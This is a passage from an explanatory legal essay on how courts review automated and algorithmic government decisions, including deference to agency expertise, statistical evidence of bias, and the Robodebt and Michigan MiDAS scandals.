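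The High Court followed *Johnson* and found this irrational. In *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021), the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Lord Justice Underhill, who had also sat in *Johnson*, called the resemblance between the cases "superficial".

The scheme was designed for monthly pay, which Johnson received, and her wages fell in the wrong period only because of how banks work. Moving them back was "fine-tuning" that helped the scheme work as intended. Pantellerisco's pay cycle, however, did not match the calendar month on which the government had deliberately based the whole scheme. To help her, the computer would have had to count money that her employer had not yet paid, which an official said could make the calculations unreliable. Underhill admitted that the department had not explained these concerns in detail but thought they deserved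 respect, particularly as both Houses of Parliament had approved the regulations.

It also did not matter much that the department had apparently not foreseen the problem. Underhill said that courts cannot expect perfection from such a complex scheme, and that correcting a rule later does not prove it was irrational. He would have intervened if the department had irrationally failed to adopt a straightforward solution. Pantellerisco's lawyer had proposed counting hours instead of earnings, but the government had deliberately stopped counting hours.

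The size of the loss clearly did not decide these cases, since Pantellerisco was losing about ten times as much as Johnson. A claimant's chances seem to depend more on whether the rule defeats its own purpose and whether she can show the court a limited, workable correction. Hall mentions one that the judges did not consider, which was to lower the earnings threshold to £525.44, the least that anyone working 16 hours a week at the minimum wage would receive in an assessment period. This would have exempted some monthly-paid people working slightly under 15 hours a week, but the computer would not have had to count any made-up income.

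The Supreme Court refused permission to appeal in August 2022. Hall notes that another claimant could still argue that the rule is discriminatory, a question neither court decided.

### When the agency has to explain its choice

American federal agencies face a stricter test than Florida's school districts did. In 1981 one agency cancelled a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Manufacturers planned to fit belts that drivers could detach, and the agency said it could no longer be sure that the rule would make people safer. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the cancellation was arbitrary. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered simply requiring airbags.

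The Court said that an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, overlooks an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise. It rejected the government's argument that the agency needed to meet only the minimum rationality the Constitution requires of a statute. An agency that cites the teacher-score cases to defend its software is therefore using the wrong standard.

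*State Farm* would require the agency to show that it had considered the fraud tool's error rates and had a sensible explanation for how it used the flags. If the agency had never worked out how many of the people it flagged were honest, it would have overlooked an important aspect of the problem. If it knew that 73% were honest and still called a flag reliable proof of fraud, its explanation would contradict its own evidence. The agency would probably win, however, if it used the tool only to choose which claims to investigate and explained it that way.

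Canadian courts start from the reasons given to the person affected. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies who were living there under false names. The official in charge of citizenship cancelled his certificate in 2014 under an exception for children of foreign governments' employees. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for him because the official had not dealt with strong signs that the exception applied only to children whose parents had diplomatic privileges. The judges said that a decision must rest on coherent reasoning and be justified by the facts and the law. If reasons are required, the official's own reasons must justify the result, and a court should not write better ones. The reasons must explain more when the consequences for the person are more serious.

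A refusal letter that says only "our system identified your claim as high risk" should fail this test, because it gives no reasoning connecting the claimant's circumstances to fraud. A letter written by a language model could pass even if its reasons did not produce the decision, because under *Vavilov* courts mainly check whether the reasons hold together and fit the evidence. This may partly explain why applicants who complained about Canada's visa software did so badly.

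### Whether a gentler tool would do

Proportionality is the most demanding test because the court can ask whether the government should have done something else. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the UK Supreme Court set out four questions. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right? Is the measure rationally connected to the aim? Could a less intrusive measure have been used without unacceptably compromising the aim? Do the benefits outweigh the harm to the people affected? The Treasury had cut an Iranian bank off from the British financial system to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. It lost because it could not justify singling out one bank for a risk that other Iranian banks also posed.

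Preventing fraud is an important aim and the fraud tool serves it, so the agency could easily answer the first two questions. The third is easier to test with software than with a human official, because an expert can change the threshold and count the results. Suppose a stricter setting caught 70% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flagged only 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 1,400 fraudulent claims and 980 honest ones. The agency would miss 400 more frauds but avoid wrongly flagging 3,920 innocent people. It could reply that missing those frauds compromises its aim too much, but it would need evidence to defend that choice.

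The agency could also keep the original setting and change what happens after a flag. Asking 4,900 honest people for a payslip would inconvenience them, while stopping their benefits during an investigation could leave them unable to pay the rent. A court might well allow the payslip request and forbid the suspension, even though the software and its error rate would be the same.

It is less clear how much the number of people affected should count. In *Bridges*, the police facial recognition case, the claimant argued that the judges should weigh the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The Court of Appeal disagreed because it thought the effect on him was negligible and did not become weightier when many other people experienced it too. That reasoning would not help the benefits agency much, since losing the rent money is serious for each person affected.

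## Deciding how far to defer to the agency's expertise

Whichever test a court applies to the result, the agency can argue that it knows more about fraud, medicine or statistics than the judge. Deference is the weight a court gives to an agency's judgment because of its expertise or legal role. The right amount depends on whether the agency was interpreting the law, finding facts or choosing a policy, and a single program can involve all three.

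The fraud tool that wrongly flagged 4,900 honest claimants can raise questions of law, fact and policy. If its programmers counted every late report of earnings as fraud, including honest mistakes, they were interpreting the statute. The estimate that the tool flags 5% of honest claims is a finding of fact, which investigators can check. Choosing a stricter threshold, which would miss more frauds but spare more innocent people, is a policy decision. Statisticians can calculate these effects, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide how many innocent people the state should trouble to catch one fraudster.

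### What *Loper Bright* ended

For forty years, American courts often deferred to federal agencies on the law as well. In *Chevron* (1984), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had treated all the polluting equipment within one industrial grouping as a single "stationary source". The Clean Air Act did not settle whether it could, and the Supreme Court accepted the EPA's reading because it was permissible. Under the rule that developed from the case, judges had to accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently.

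The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a challenge to a federal fisheries rule. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that section 706 requires the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law", and added that courts, unlike agencies, have special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities. So if a benefits program counts a lodger as a member of the claimant's household, a federal judge must now decide independently whether the statute means that, even if the agency has spent years building a computer system around its own reading.

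The case left agencies with more influence than the headlines suggested. A judge may still find an agency's interpretation persuasive, depending on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. Congress can also give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term or to do what is "appropriate". The court then decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Roberts also noted that section 706 itself requires courts to review policy choices and factual findings deferentially.

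Courts in other countries defer to different degrees. Canadian courts, following *Vavilov*, usually ask only whether an official's reading of the statute was reasonable, while English judges generally decide for themselves what a statute means.

### Nuclear waste and an oil railway

Government lawyers defending a technical judgment often cite *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak. An environmental group objected that nobody could be sure of this, and the appeal court agreed that the assumption was arbitrary. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise, "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

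Her other reasons get less attention. The commission had made the assumption for a limited purpose, and it was one figure in a table that was cautious overall. The table assumed, for instance, that all the radioactive gases would escape before anyone sealed the site, which probably overstated the harm. The commission had also admitted that water might get into the salt beds after an earthquake fault, a meteor strike or human intrusion, and its staff had modelled where the contaminated water would flow.

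Courts have much less reason to defer in this way to a fraud score. A benefits agency can investigate a few hundred flagged claims and count how many were honest, whereas no one can wait thousands of years to see whether a waste site leaks. O'Connor contrasted scientific predictions with "simple findings of fact". If the agency has not checked a sample of claims, it is asking the court to defer to a guess about the score's accuracy.

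The Court was similarly deferential in *Seven County*, a 2025 case about a planned 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah. Federal law required a "detailed" statement of the project's environmental effects, and the Surface Transportation Board had published one that ran to more than 3,600 pages. The appeal court thought the board should have looked harder at the extra drilling and refining the railway would cause. The justices reversed by eight votes to none, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that courts should give such agency choices substantial deference and "should not micromanage" them if they are reasonable.

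He also wrote that the meaning of "detailed" is a question of law, which under *Loper Bright* a court decides for itself. Yet he treated whether this statement was detailed enough as mainly a matter for the agency. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), objects that the Court spent only a few sentences on this distinction and gave no principle for drawing it. Whether a court classifies a question as one of law or one for the agency can now decide the case. The classification mattered less before 2024, because the agency got some deference either way.

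When agencies use software, litigants will also dispute whether a question is legal or technical. Suppose a statute gives a benefit to people who are "unable to work", and the agency pays anyone whose medical score is below 40. The claimant will argue that the cut-off misreads the statute, and the agency will call it a technical judgment about where incapacity begins. The claimant's argument seems stronger if the agency chose 40 to save money. The agency's argument seems stronger if it followed up people who had scored 35 and 45 to see whether they could hold a job, and then chose 40. *Seven County* concerned an environmental law that imposes only procedural duties, so a court could also decline to extend the decision's language on deference to individual benefits.

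### How courts reviewed models before machine learning

American judges have been reviewing government computer models since the 1970s, mostly in disputes about pollution. *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling* (McGarity and Wagner, 2003) surveys thirty years of challenges to the EPA's models and finds that courts generally defer if the agency fully explains its choices, especially the disputed ones. It quotes a 1993 ruling about logging, in which the judge accepted the Forest Service's use of a wildlife model. The agency had to disclose the data and assumptions, let the public comment on them, and make the final decision itself rather than leave it to the computer.

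Judges accept that every model simplifies, so a company that argues only that a model could be more accurate will usually lose. But if the company shows that the model does not work in its situation, the agency must defend the model in full, and the court will reject the model unless it has a "rational relationship" to what it represents. In a 1994 case, the EPA had used a standard model of how gases spread to predict how much of an industrial chemical, MDI, would reach the air around factories. The manufacturers showed that MDI is a solid even at 37°C, so it would not be released as a gas. The EPA lost because it could not explain why the model still applied.

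McGarity and Wagner report that courts give agencies little deference in such disputes. Modellers call the conditions a model was built for its "application niche". This idea would help a self-employed claimant if an agency had scored her with a program trained on people with monthly wages. She would need to show only that the program did not work for people like her, not that it was bad in general.

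### The same figures, rejected and then accepted

A dispute about power stations shows how much an agency's explanation matters. In 1998 the EPA ordered 22 states and the District of Columbia to reduce emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone. To set each state's limit for 2007, it had to predict how much fuel the state's power stations would burn. It started with actual use in 1995 or 1996 and added growth predicted by a computer program, the Integrated Planning Model. But for the years from 1996 to 2007, it used the growth the program had predicted for 2001 to 2010.

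Suppose a state's power stations burned 100 units of fuel in 1996 and the program predicted 3% growth between 2001 and 2010. The EPA would then predict 103 units for 2007. If the state had burned 106 units in 1998, the prediction would already look too low. This is roughly what happened in Michigan and West Virginia, where power stations used more fuel in 1998 than the EPA had predicted for 2007. For some states, the method even implied that fuel use would fall over the decade.

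In *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2001), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia sent the growth figures back to the agency. The court accepted that the EPA could use the model and that its method might have been reasonable. But the EPA already had the model's predictions for 1996 to 2001 and for 2007, had used them elsewhere in the same project, and never explained why it had not used them here. The judges said the EPA had to do more than assert that its choice was reasonable.

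The EPA kept every growth rate but defended them better. It explained that the 2001–2010 predictions used one consistent set of assumptions for all the states, and that adding more years would have meant simplifying the model in other ways. It also produced new evidence that fuel use in Michigan and West Virginia had since dropped significantly, along with historical records showing that use could fall for several years at a time. In *State of West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the same court upheld the figures. The judges found that the EPA should have invited comments on some of the new material, but the states could not show that the omission had made a difference.

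The litigation achieved something, even though the states ended up with the growth rates they had started with. The court had asked the EPA to explain a visible conflict between its model and the real world, and the agency did so with data that its opponents could check. If fuel use in the two states had kept rising, the court should have rejected the figures, however well written the agency's explanation was.

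### Whose expertise is it?

The EPA could defend its model because its staff knew what the model assumed and why. But nobody at an agency chooses the patterns that a learned model finds, so when the agency asks a court to defer to its expertise, it is hard to say whose expertise that is. The caseworker may know only the score. The agency's statisticians may know how often the score is wrong but not why someone received a particular score. The company that built the system may know little about disability or housing.

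Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, American scholars of regulation, think the agency's expertise in choosing and testing the system can be enough to justify deference. They argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that a learning algorithm is a tool, comparable in some ways to a measuring instrument, and that officials still decide what it should measure and what to do with the result. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), they applied this to the duty to give reasons. An agency could meet that duty by explaining the objective it had set and showing that the algorithm was designed to pursue it and performed as intended in tests on new data. They expected courts to defer to such an explanation, as they do to other technical judgments.

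In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), the American law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron point out that Congress and the courts tolerate powerful agencies largely because officials have expertise and can respond flexibly to new situations. They see automation as a threat to the agencies themselves, because an agency that hands its decisions to a system its staff cannot explain gives up the qualities that justified its power. They still want agencies to use technology, but to choose technology that adds to their expertise.

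Coglianese and Lehr have the stronger case where someone can find out later whether the system was right. People used thermometers successfully long before they understood heat, because they could compare one thermometer with another. An agency can likewise test a program that matches tax records by comparing its results with a sample that staff have matched carefully by hand. If the program makes fewer mistakes than the staff do, a judge has good reason to trust it, even without knowing how it works.

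Their argument is much weaker where the test relies on the same assumptions as the system. Suppose the agency trains the fraud tool on claims that investigators marked as fraudulent, and those investigators were quicker to suspect people who had recently moved. If the agency then tests the tool on other claims marked by the same investigators, it will score well because it has learned to flag the same people. The score would measure how often the tool agrees with the investigators rather than how well it detects fraud. For some decisions, such as how many hours of care a disabled person needs, there may be no later event that shows who was right.

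Agencies have always relied on outside laboratories and consultants whose work they did not fully understand, so Calo and Citron's argument cannot mean that officials must master every tool. It applies best to agencies that cannot answer basic questions about what they bought. Houston's school district neither saw the code behind its teachers' scores nor audited the scores, so it had very little expertise for a court to defer to, however much the vendor knew. Systems that outperform every human expert are a harder case, because an agency may be able to prove that they work but have nobody who can assess their reasoning.

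### When a language model writes the explanation

Language models pose a different problem because they can make an agency look more expert than it is. Judges have long treated a thorough explanation as a sign that the agency thought carefully. According to McGarity and Wagner, almost all the successful challenges to EPA models involved vague replies to plausible, well-documented criticism. An agency can now have a language model write a specific, fluent reply to every critic before any official has read the criticism. A model could draft such replies to all of the more than 1,900 comments that the railway board received in *Seven County*.

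In *Baltimore Gas*, O'Connor called the volume of the commission's proceedings impressive but thought it far more important that the commission had digested the material. Because language models can write well, it is now much harder to tell from the text whether an agency has done so. A court would do better to look for work that requires more than good writing, such as the EPA's later figures on fuel use, and for records of which official checked the draft and what that person changed.

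Deference should also depend on whether the agency is interpreting law or finding facts. If a language model drafts an agency's interpretation of a statute, a federal judge can assess the argument on its merits, because its soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it. But the agency should get the extra respect that *Loper Bright* allows for experience and consistency only if its own staff considered the point. If the model drafts a finding of fact, such as whether a claimant's illness prevents her from working, and nobody checks it, the court should give it no deference.

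The humanities grants case is an extreme example. Judge McMahon held that the government was responsible for ChatGPT's labels because two men new to grant-making had adopted them, but adopting the labels did not make either man an expert.

### How Dutch judges deferred for too long

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal shows how much harm deference can do. The tax authority paid parents an allowance in advance towards the cost of childcare, and parents had to pay the rest. If they could not prove they had paid their whole share, the authority demanded back the entire year's allowance, even when only a small sum was missing.

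Suppose a year of childcare cost €10,000, the allowance covered €8,000, and the parents could prove that they had paid €1,500 of their €2,000 share. With the allowance, that accounted for 95% of the cost, so a proportional calculation would have entitled them to €7,600 and left them €400 to repay. Under the authority's all-or-nothing approach, they had to repay the full €8,000.

The Dutch Council of State upheld this approach for years. It accepted that the legislation gave the authority no choice, so it did not ask whether the demands were proportionate. On 23 October 2019 the court changed its reading of the legislation, which Parliament had not rewritten in the meantime. It held that parents who had paid part of the cost could be entitled to part of the allowance, and that the authority had to weigh the consequences for the family before deciding how much to recover.

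A parliamentary inquiry criticised the administrative courts as well as the government in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month. In 2021 the Council of State published a review of its own rulings, in which it admitted that it had kept to the strict approach for too long and that parents had not received the legal protection they needed.

The scandal involved a risk model that the authority used to select applications for checking. In 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found that the model's use of applicants' nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. But the rulings that the Council of State regretted were about the repayment rule, which any judge could understand without technical expertise.

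The judges did more than defer to the tax authority's expertise. They adopted its reading of the legislation as their own, then followed their earlier rulings in case after case. A rule like *Loper Bright*'s, which requires judges to interpret statutes independently, would not necessarily have prevented this. More attention to the results might have helped, since the size of the demands was in the files all along.

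### What should earn deference

An agency has the best claim to deference if someone independent has tested its system on the kind of people it now scores. McGarity and Wagner describe a 1980s case in which the EPA relied on a standard air-pollution model to let two power stations on the shore of Lake Erie increase their emissions by 400%. A federal appeals court rejected the decision because nobody had tested the model at the site, where the lake affected the weather. The judges later clarified that agencies need not test every model at every site. McGarity and Wagner think the ruling was probably an outlier, but its reasoning applies well to a risk score that an agency has bought from another state or country.

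The agency should also know the tool's error rates, including those for groups the tool may treat differently, and its tests must be large enough to estimate these rates reliably. If the agency tested 2,000 honest claimants and the tool wrongly flagged 100, the true rate is probably between about 4% and 6%. If only 20 of those claimants were self-employed and the tool wrongly flagged one, the measured rate for that group is also 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 25%. If a self-employed claimant challenges the tool's accuracy, a court should not accept the overall rate as an answer.

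Error rates go out of date as the rules, the claimants and the software change, so the agency needs to keep checking them. Monitoring can help the agency in court, as the new data on fuel use helped the EPA, but it can also damage the agency's case, which may tempt some agencies not to check. English law already requires public bodies to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. Sales thinks courts could discourage agencies from avoiding checks by applying that duty to the risk of bias in a system. He also suggests that judges might review a decision more or less strictly depending on how opaque the system is.

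Sales would have judges examine whether the official considered how uncertain the link between the inputs and the prediction is, and how important the facts the system leaves out are. Someone must be able to answer those questions, and he notes that policy experts have recommended naming a human official who is accountable for every decision, automated or not. Naming an official does little good unless that person knows which claimants the system handles badly, what a score cannot establish and when staff should ignore it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was able to list the ways its assumption about buried waste might fail, including a meteor strike. A court has little reason to defer to a benefits official who cannot do the same for a fraud score.

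## Proving and remedying errors repeated across thousands of cases

An agency's error rates affect everyone its system scores, but judicial review usually puts only one person's file before the judge, and some faults can't be seen in a single file. Suppose an agency refuses 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 24% from another, although the two groups are equally entitled. Of every 1,000 applicants in the first group, it refuses 300, which is 60 more than it would at the second group's rate, but nobody can tell which 60. A judge who opens one of the 300 files will probably find a defensible reason for the refusal, because the agency would have refused 240 of those applicants even at the lower rate.

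Sales observes that the English Administrative Court has no formal process for examining claims about the same algorithm together. He suggests that courts and lawyers look for cases that raise a common fault and run them as pilot cases or group litigation, but someone still has to show that the fault exists.

### When a gap is more than luck

Even a fair system will refuse slightly different shares of two groups by chance. To test whether a gap is larger than chance would normally produce, statisticians calculate z, which is the gap divided by its standard error (the typical size of a chance gap).

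With 100 people in each group and an overall refusal rate of 27%, the standard error of the gap is √(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or about 0.063. The gap of 0.06 is therefore about one standard error. With more people, the standard error shrinks and the same gap becomes much harder to attribute to chance.

| People in each group | Refusals | Standard error | z | How often luck alone would produce a gap this big |
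|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 and 24 | 6.3 points | 1.0 | About 1 time in 3 |
| 1,000 | 300 and 240 | 2.0 points | 3.0 | About 1 time in 400 |

Statisticians usually consider luck a poor explanation for a gap once z reaches about 2. A six-point gap reaches that threshold with roughly 420 people in each group, so a law centre with 100 clients from each group can't prove it, while the agency could do so quickly. Anyone who compares twenty pairs of groups should also expect one of them to reach the threshold by luck.

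A high z-score doesn't explain why two groups' refusal rates differ. Suppose an agency runs two benefits and refuses 40% of claims for one and 20% for the other, whoever applies. If half of the first group's claims are for the stricter benefit, its overall refusal rate is 30%. If only a fifth of the second group's are, its rate is 24%. The gap is real, but it arises only because the groups claim the two benefits in different proportions.

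English law doesn't always require claimants to explain why a test puts them at a disadvantage. *A Numbers Game* (Rose, 2021), a lecture by the judge who had decided Danielle Johnson's Universal Credit case, discusses a Home Office promotion test that older and ethnic-minority candidates passed less often, for reasons nobody knew. The Supreme Court held in *Essop* (2017) that the candidates could claim indirect discrimination without establishing the reason, though the employer could still defend the test by showing that it was justified.

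The gap must also be big enough to matter. With 100,000 people in each group, refusal rates of 27.3% and 26.7% produce a z of about 3 as well, although few people would consider that gap serious. In a case from the 1990s about protection from unfair dismissal, the proportion of women who qualified was about nine-tenths of the proportion of men. The House of Lords decided by three to two that this difference required a justification.

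Judges handle statistical evidence inconsistently. When the trade union UNISON challenged fees for employment tribunals, figures showing a sharp fall in claims helped it win in the Supreme Court. But in *Roberts*, a case about police stop-and-search powers, the High Court refused to choose between rival statistics without proper expert reports. Rose points out that trade-mark judges decide before trial whether a party may run a survey and check how it was done, whereas public-law judges commonly first see the statistics at the hearing. The trade-mark practice would work well for claims about software, because the judge could decide early which figures the agency must produce.

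### Who holds the figures

The agency normally has the only complete set of outcomes, and it may never have recorded the applicants' ethnicity. A claimant can sometimes get totals without getting the program's code. *A Biased Fraud Detection Algorithm* (Zußner, 2026) considers an invented case in which a program flags a foreigner for suspected benefit fraud. In Austria, a campaign group could ask how many citizens and how many foreigners the program had flagged, provided the answer revealed no personal data.

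Winning the statistical argument might not help Capone himself. The German contributors to the same study think a court would uphold the repayment order, since he can't show that he was entitled to the money, however the agency chose him for checking. He can't demand to keep it merely because the program overlooks citizens who cheat. This seems right about the debt, but it leaves the biased program running, so somebody needs to be able to challenge the screening separately.

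### What South Wales Police had not checked

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, complained that police cameras had scanned his face in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at an arena the following March. Software compared passing faces with a watchlist and alerted an officer to possible matches. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the law left the police too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also held that the police had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

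Bridges argued that the police had never properly checked the software for bias, not that it was biased. The lower court had thought this argument unreal because no evidence of bias had emerged. The Court of Appeal replied that this reasoning was backwards, because the duty exists so that a public body doesn't overlook something it ought to find out. The body need only take reasonable steps, but it can't pass the duty to a supplier. The duty applies to trials of new technology as much as to finished systems.

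The police answered that a person checked every match before anyone acted on it. But people misidentify faces too, and their checks did not show whether the software was biased. The police also cited figures for 290 alerts, in which an officer, Dominic Edgell, saw no bias.

| | Alerts | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |

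This gap has a z-score of about 3, which would be striking if each alert were independent of the others. But a number of the false alerts for women involved two people on the watchlist whose features were so generic that they matched many faces.

The judges' more basic objection was that Edgell knew who had set off an alert but not who had walked past without one. If 50,000 men and 20,000 women had passed the cameras, the software would have wrongly flagged about 25 in every 10,000 men and 42 in every 10,000 women. If 30,000 men and 50,000 women had passed, the same false alerts would have meant rates of about 41 for men and 17 for women. The police didn't know how many of each had passed, because they deleted the other faces almost at once to protect people's privacy. The court accepted that they could not recover those numbers but said that the software still needed testing.

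The police could have tested the facial recognition software on volunteers without risking anyone's privacy. The National Physical Laboratory later tested it for the South Wales and London forces. In 2023 it reported no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at a strict match setting, but more false matches for Black people at looser settings. This finding is useful for choosing a setting, but Bridges did not have to prove such a difference to win his case.

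The equality duty is about process, so a force that investigates and weighs the results properly has complied with it, even if some bias remains. Bridges would then have to show actual discrimination, a different and harder claim. His remedy was also modest. Both sides agreed that a declaration was enough, and the court adopted the police's wording and did not order them to stop using facial recognition.

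### Why an error rate may not be enough

In *R (on the application of A) v Secretary of State* (2021), the UK Supreme Court limited challenges to whole systems. A, a convicted child sex offender, challenged Home Office guidance on when police may tell members of the public about someone's record. He said the guidance did not explain well enough when officers must first hear from that person, and argued that guidance is unlawful if it creates an unacceptable risk of unfair treatment.

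The court unanimously rejected that test. Guidance is unlawful if it directs or encourages officials to break the law, and judges decide this by comparing what the guidance requires with what the law requires. The judges asked whether officials could follow the policy lawfully, or whether its requirements meant that "a material and identifiable number of cases" would be handled unlawfully. They thought the "unacceptable risk" test did not specify how much risk was too much and would draw courts into statistical exercises for which they are badly equipped.

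Daly, a public law scholar, describes a companion case about guidance that told officials to treat asylum seekers as adults if there was no other evidence and their appearance and demeanour very strongly suggested that they were significantly over 18. The Supreme Court upheld the guidance because it did not tell anyone to act unlawfully, even though officials judging age by eye will sometimes mistake a child for an adult.

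This approach works fairly well for coded rules. If a program always counts a loan as income and the statute says otherwise, a judge can see from the rule that an identifiable group of claimants will lose money unlawfully. The judges also approved an earlier ruling, *Detention Action*, which struck down fast-track asylum appeals because the timetable was bound to be unfair to a significant number of people.

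A learned model is harder to attack in this way because nothing in it amounts to an instruction to refuse 5% of honest claimants. The error shows up only in the statistics that the court was reluctant to examine. A claimant can argue that *R (A)* concerned advice to officials who could use their own judgment, whereas no official's judgment corrects a model that decides alone. The ruling neither excludes nor endorses this argument. Even if a challenge to the policy fails, anyone an official has in fact treated unfairly is entitled to redress, whether or not the policy caused the unfair treatment, according to the text of the judgment at the National Archives.

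### Making the agency explain

Lord Sales, who co-wrote the judgment in *R (A)*, has since suggested that courts might reduce the difficulty by shifting the burden to the public authority where there are signs of a fault across an automated system. The authority would then have to explain how the system works and what results it produces beyond the claimant's own case. Courts already expect litigants to explain things that only they know. In a 2023 appeal from the Bahamas, for example, the Privy Council rejected a campaign group's argument that having to put up money for costs would stifle its claim, because the group had told it nothing about its supporters' means.

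Discrimination law offers a closer model. In *DH v Czech Republic*, Roma children made up about 2% of primary pupils in the city of Ostrava but 56% of pupils in its special schools. The figures came from a questionnaire to head teachers, and the government disputed them. The European Court of Human Rights found them good enough to create a strong presumption of discrimination, which the state then had to rebut.

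Sales does not say how strong the signs must be, and his proposal depends heavily on this. If a claimant needed a gap with a z of 2, the law centre with 100 clients in each group would fail, although it might well have noticed a real problem. If any gap were enough, agencies would spend their time explaining gaps that arose by chance. A sensible compromise would be to separate the duty to produce totals from the duty to justify the gap. A modest sign, such as the law centre's six-point gap, could oblige the agency to produce its totals, which takes little work. The agency would have to justify the gap only if those totals showed that chance was a poor explanation.

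Shifting the burden also helps only if someone suspects a pattern and is willing to sue. In Australia, the government kept demanding money from welfare recipients for years after tribunals began to find its method wrong.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 the Australian government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with tax records. The income test applied to each fortnight's earnings, but the tax office often had only annual totals, so officials, and later software, spread a year's earnings evenly across its fortnights.

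Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and properly claimed benefit for the other half. Her tax record would show A$26,000. The scheme would divide this by 26 and attribute A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It would treat the amounts attributed to those 13 fortnights as undeclared income and demand benefit back. If she disagreed, she would have to find payslips that might be several years old.

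In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that income averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and because decisions at that level were not published, the next person to challenge a debt did not know about the ruling. Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court in early 2019, but the department cancelled her debt before a judge could rule on it.

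The government had claimed about A$2,750 plus a penalty from the next challenger, Deanna Amato, and had taken her tax refund. When officials recalculated the debt from her real earnings, it came to A$1.48. On 27 November 2019 the government consented to a declaration that its demand was invalid, because averaged income could not establish that she owed the money. It had received legal advice in September that raising debts on income averaging alone was unlawful, and had stopped doing so eight days before the declaration. In May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people.

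By then lawyers had brought a class action, a single case that decides the claims of a whole group. In June 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* reports that the government agreed to pay some of them interest, in a sum of A$112 million that included legal costs. It also agreed not to pursue invalid debts and to accept declarations that some of its decisions were invalid. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the money was paid in 2022.

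A Royal Commission, which could compel officials to give evidence, reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would not comply with the law. This evidence supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2024, Gordon Legal, the firm behind the class action, appealed against its own 2021 settlement.

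The government settled again a year later. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the second settlement was worth A$548.5 million, and people had to register by 6 March 2026 to get anything. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) set aside the first settlement and approved the second on 23 June. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, and puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

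Those 125,000 are well under half of the people the scheme had pursued. Some of the others had probably moved, died or grown tired of dealing with official letters. The 2020 refunds reached far more people because the government could identify whom to repay from its own records.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. It looked for discrepancies in claims and could decide, without human involvement, that a claimant had committed fraud. It sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking after finding work. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system could find fraud by default. In some cases it also spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter, the same mistake Robodebt later made with annual earnings.

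The penalty was usually four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the agency could take wages and tax refunds to collect it.

When the agency re-examined 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, it reversed 20,965 of them, or 93%. It then reviewed another 31,206 in which staff had played some part and reversed 44%. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but nearly half of those findings were still wrong. Across both groups, the agency reversed nearly 35,000 findings.

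Claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court in April 2015, and that August the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone. In settling the lawsuit, it agreed to review past cases. It completed the review in 2017 and refunded about $21 million.

A refund doesn't compensate someone who went bankrupt in the meantime. Grant Bauserman sued the state for damages in September 2015, after the agency had demanded almost $20,000 from him. The state argued that he had missed Michigan's six-month deadline for giving notice of a claim. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that the six months had started when the agency took his money, not when it sent its decision. In 2022 the court ruled four to three that people could claim damages from the state for a breach of due process under the state constitution. The state settled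 for $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

Another group sued individual officials and the companies that had worked on MiDAS. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court let the due process claim against the officials proceed because the right to notice and a hearing before losing property was already clear. In 2023, after the parties had gathered evidence, the same court held that the officials were immune.

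### How long it took

| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
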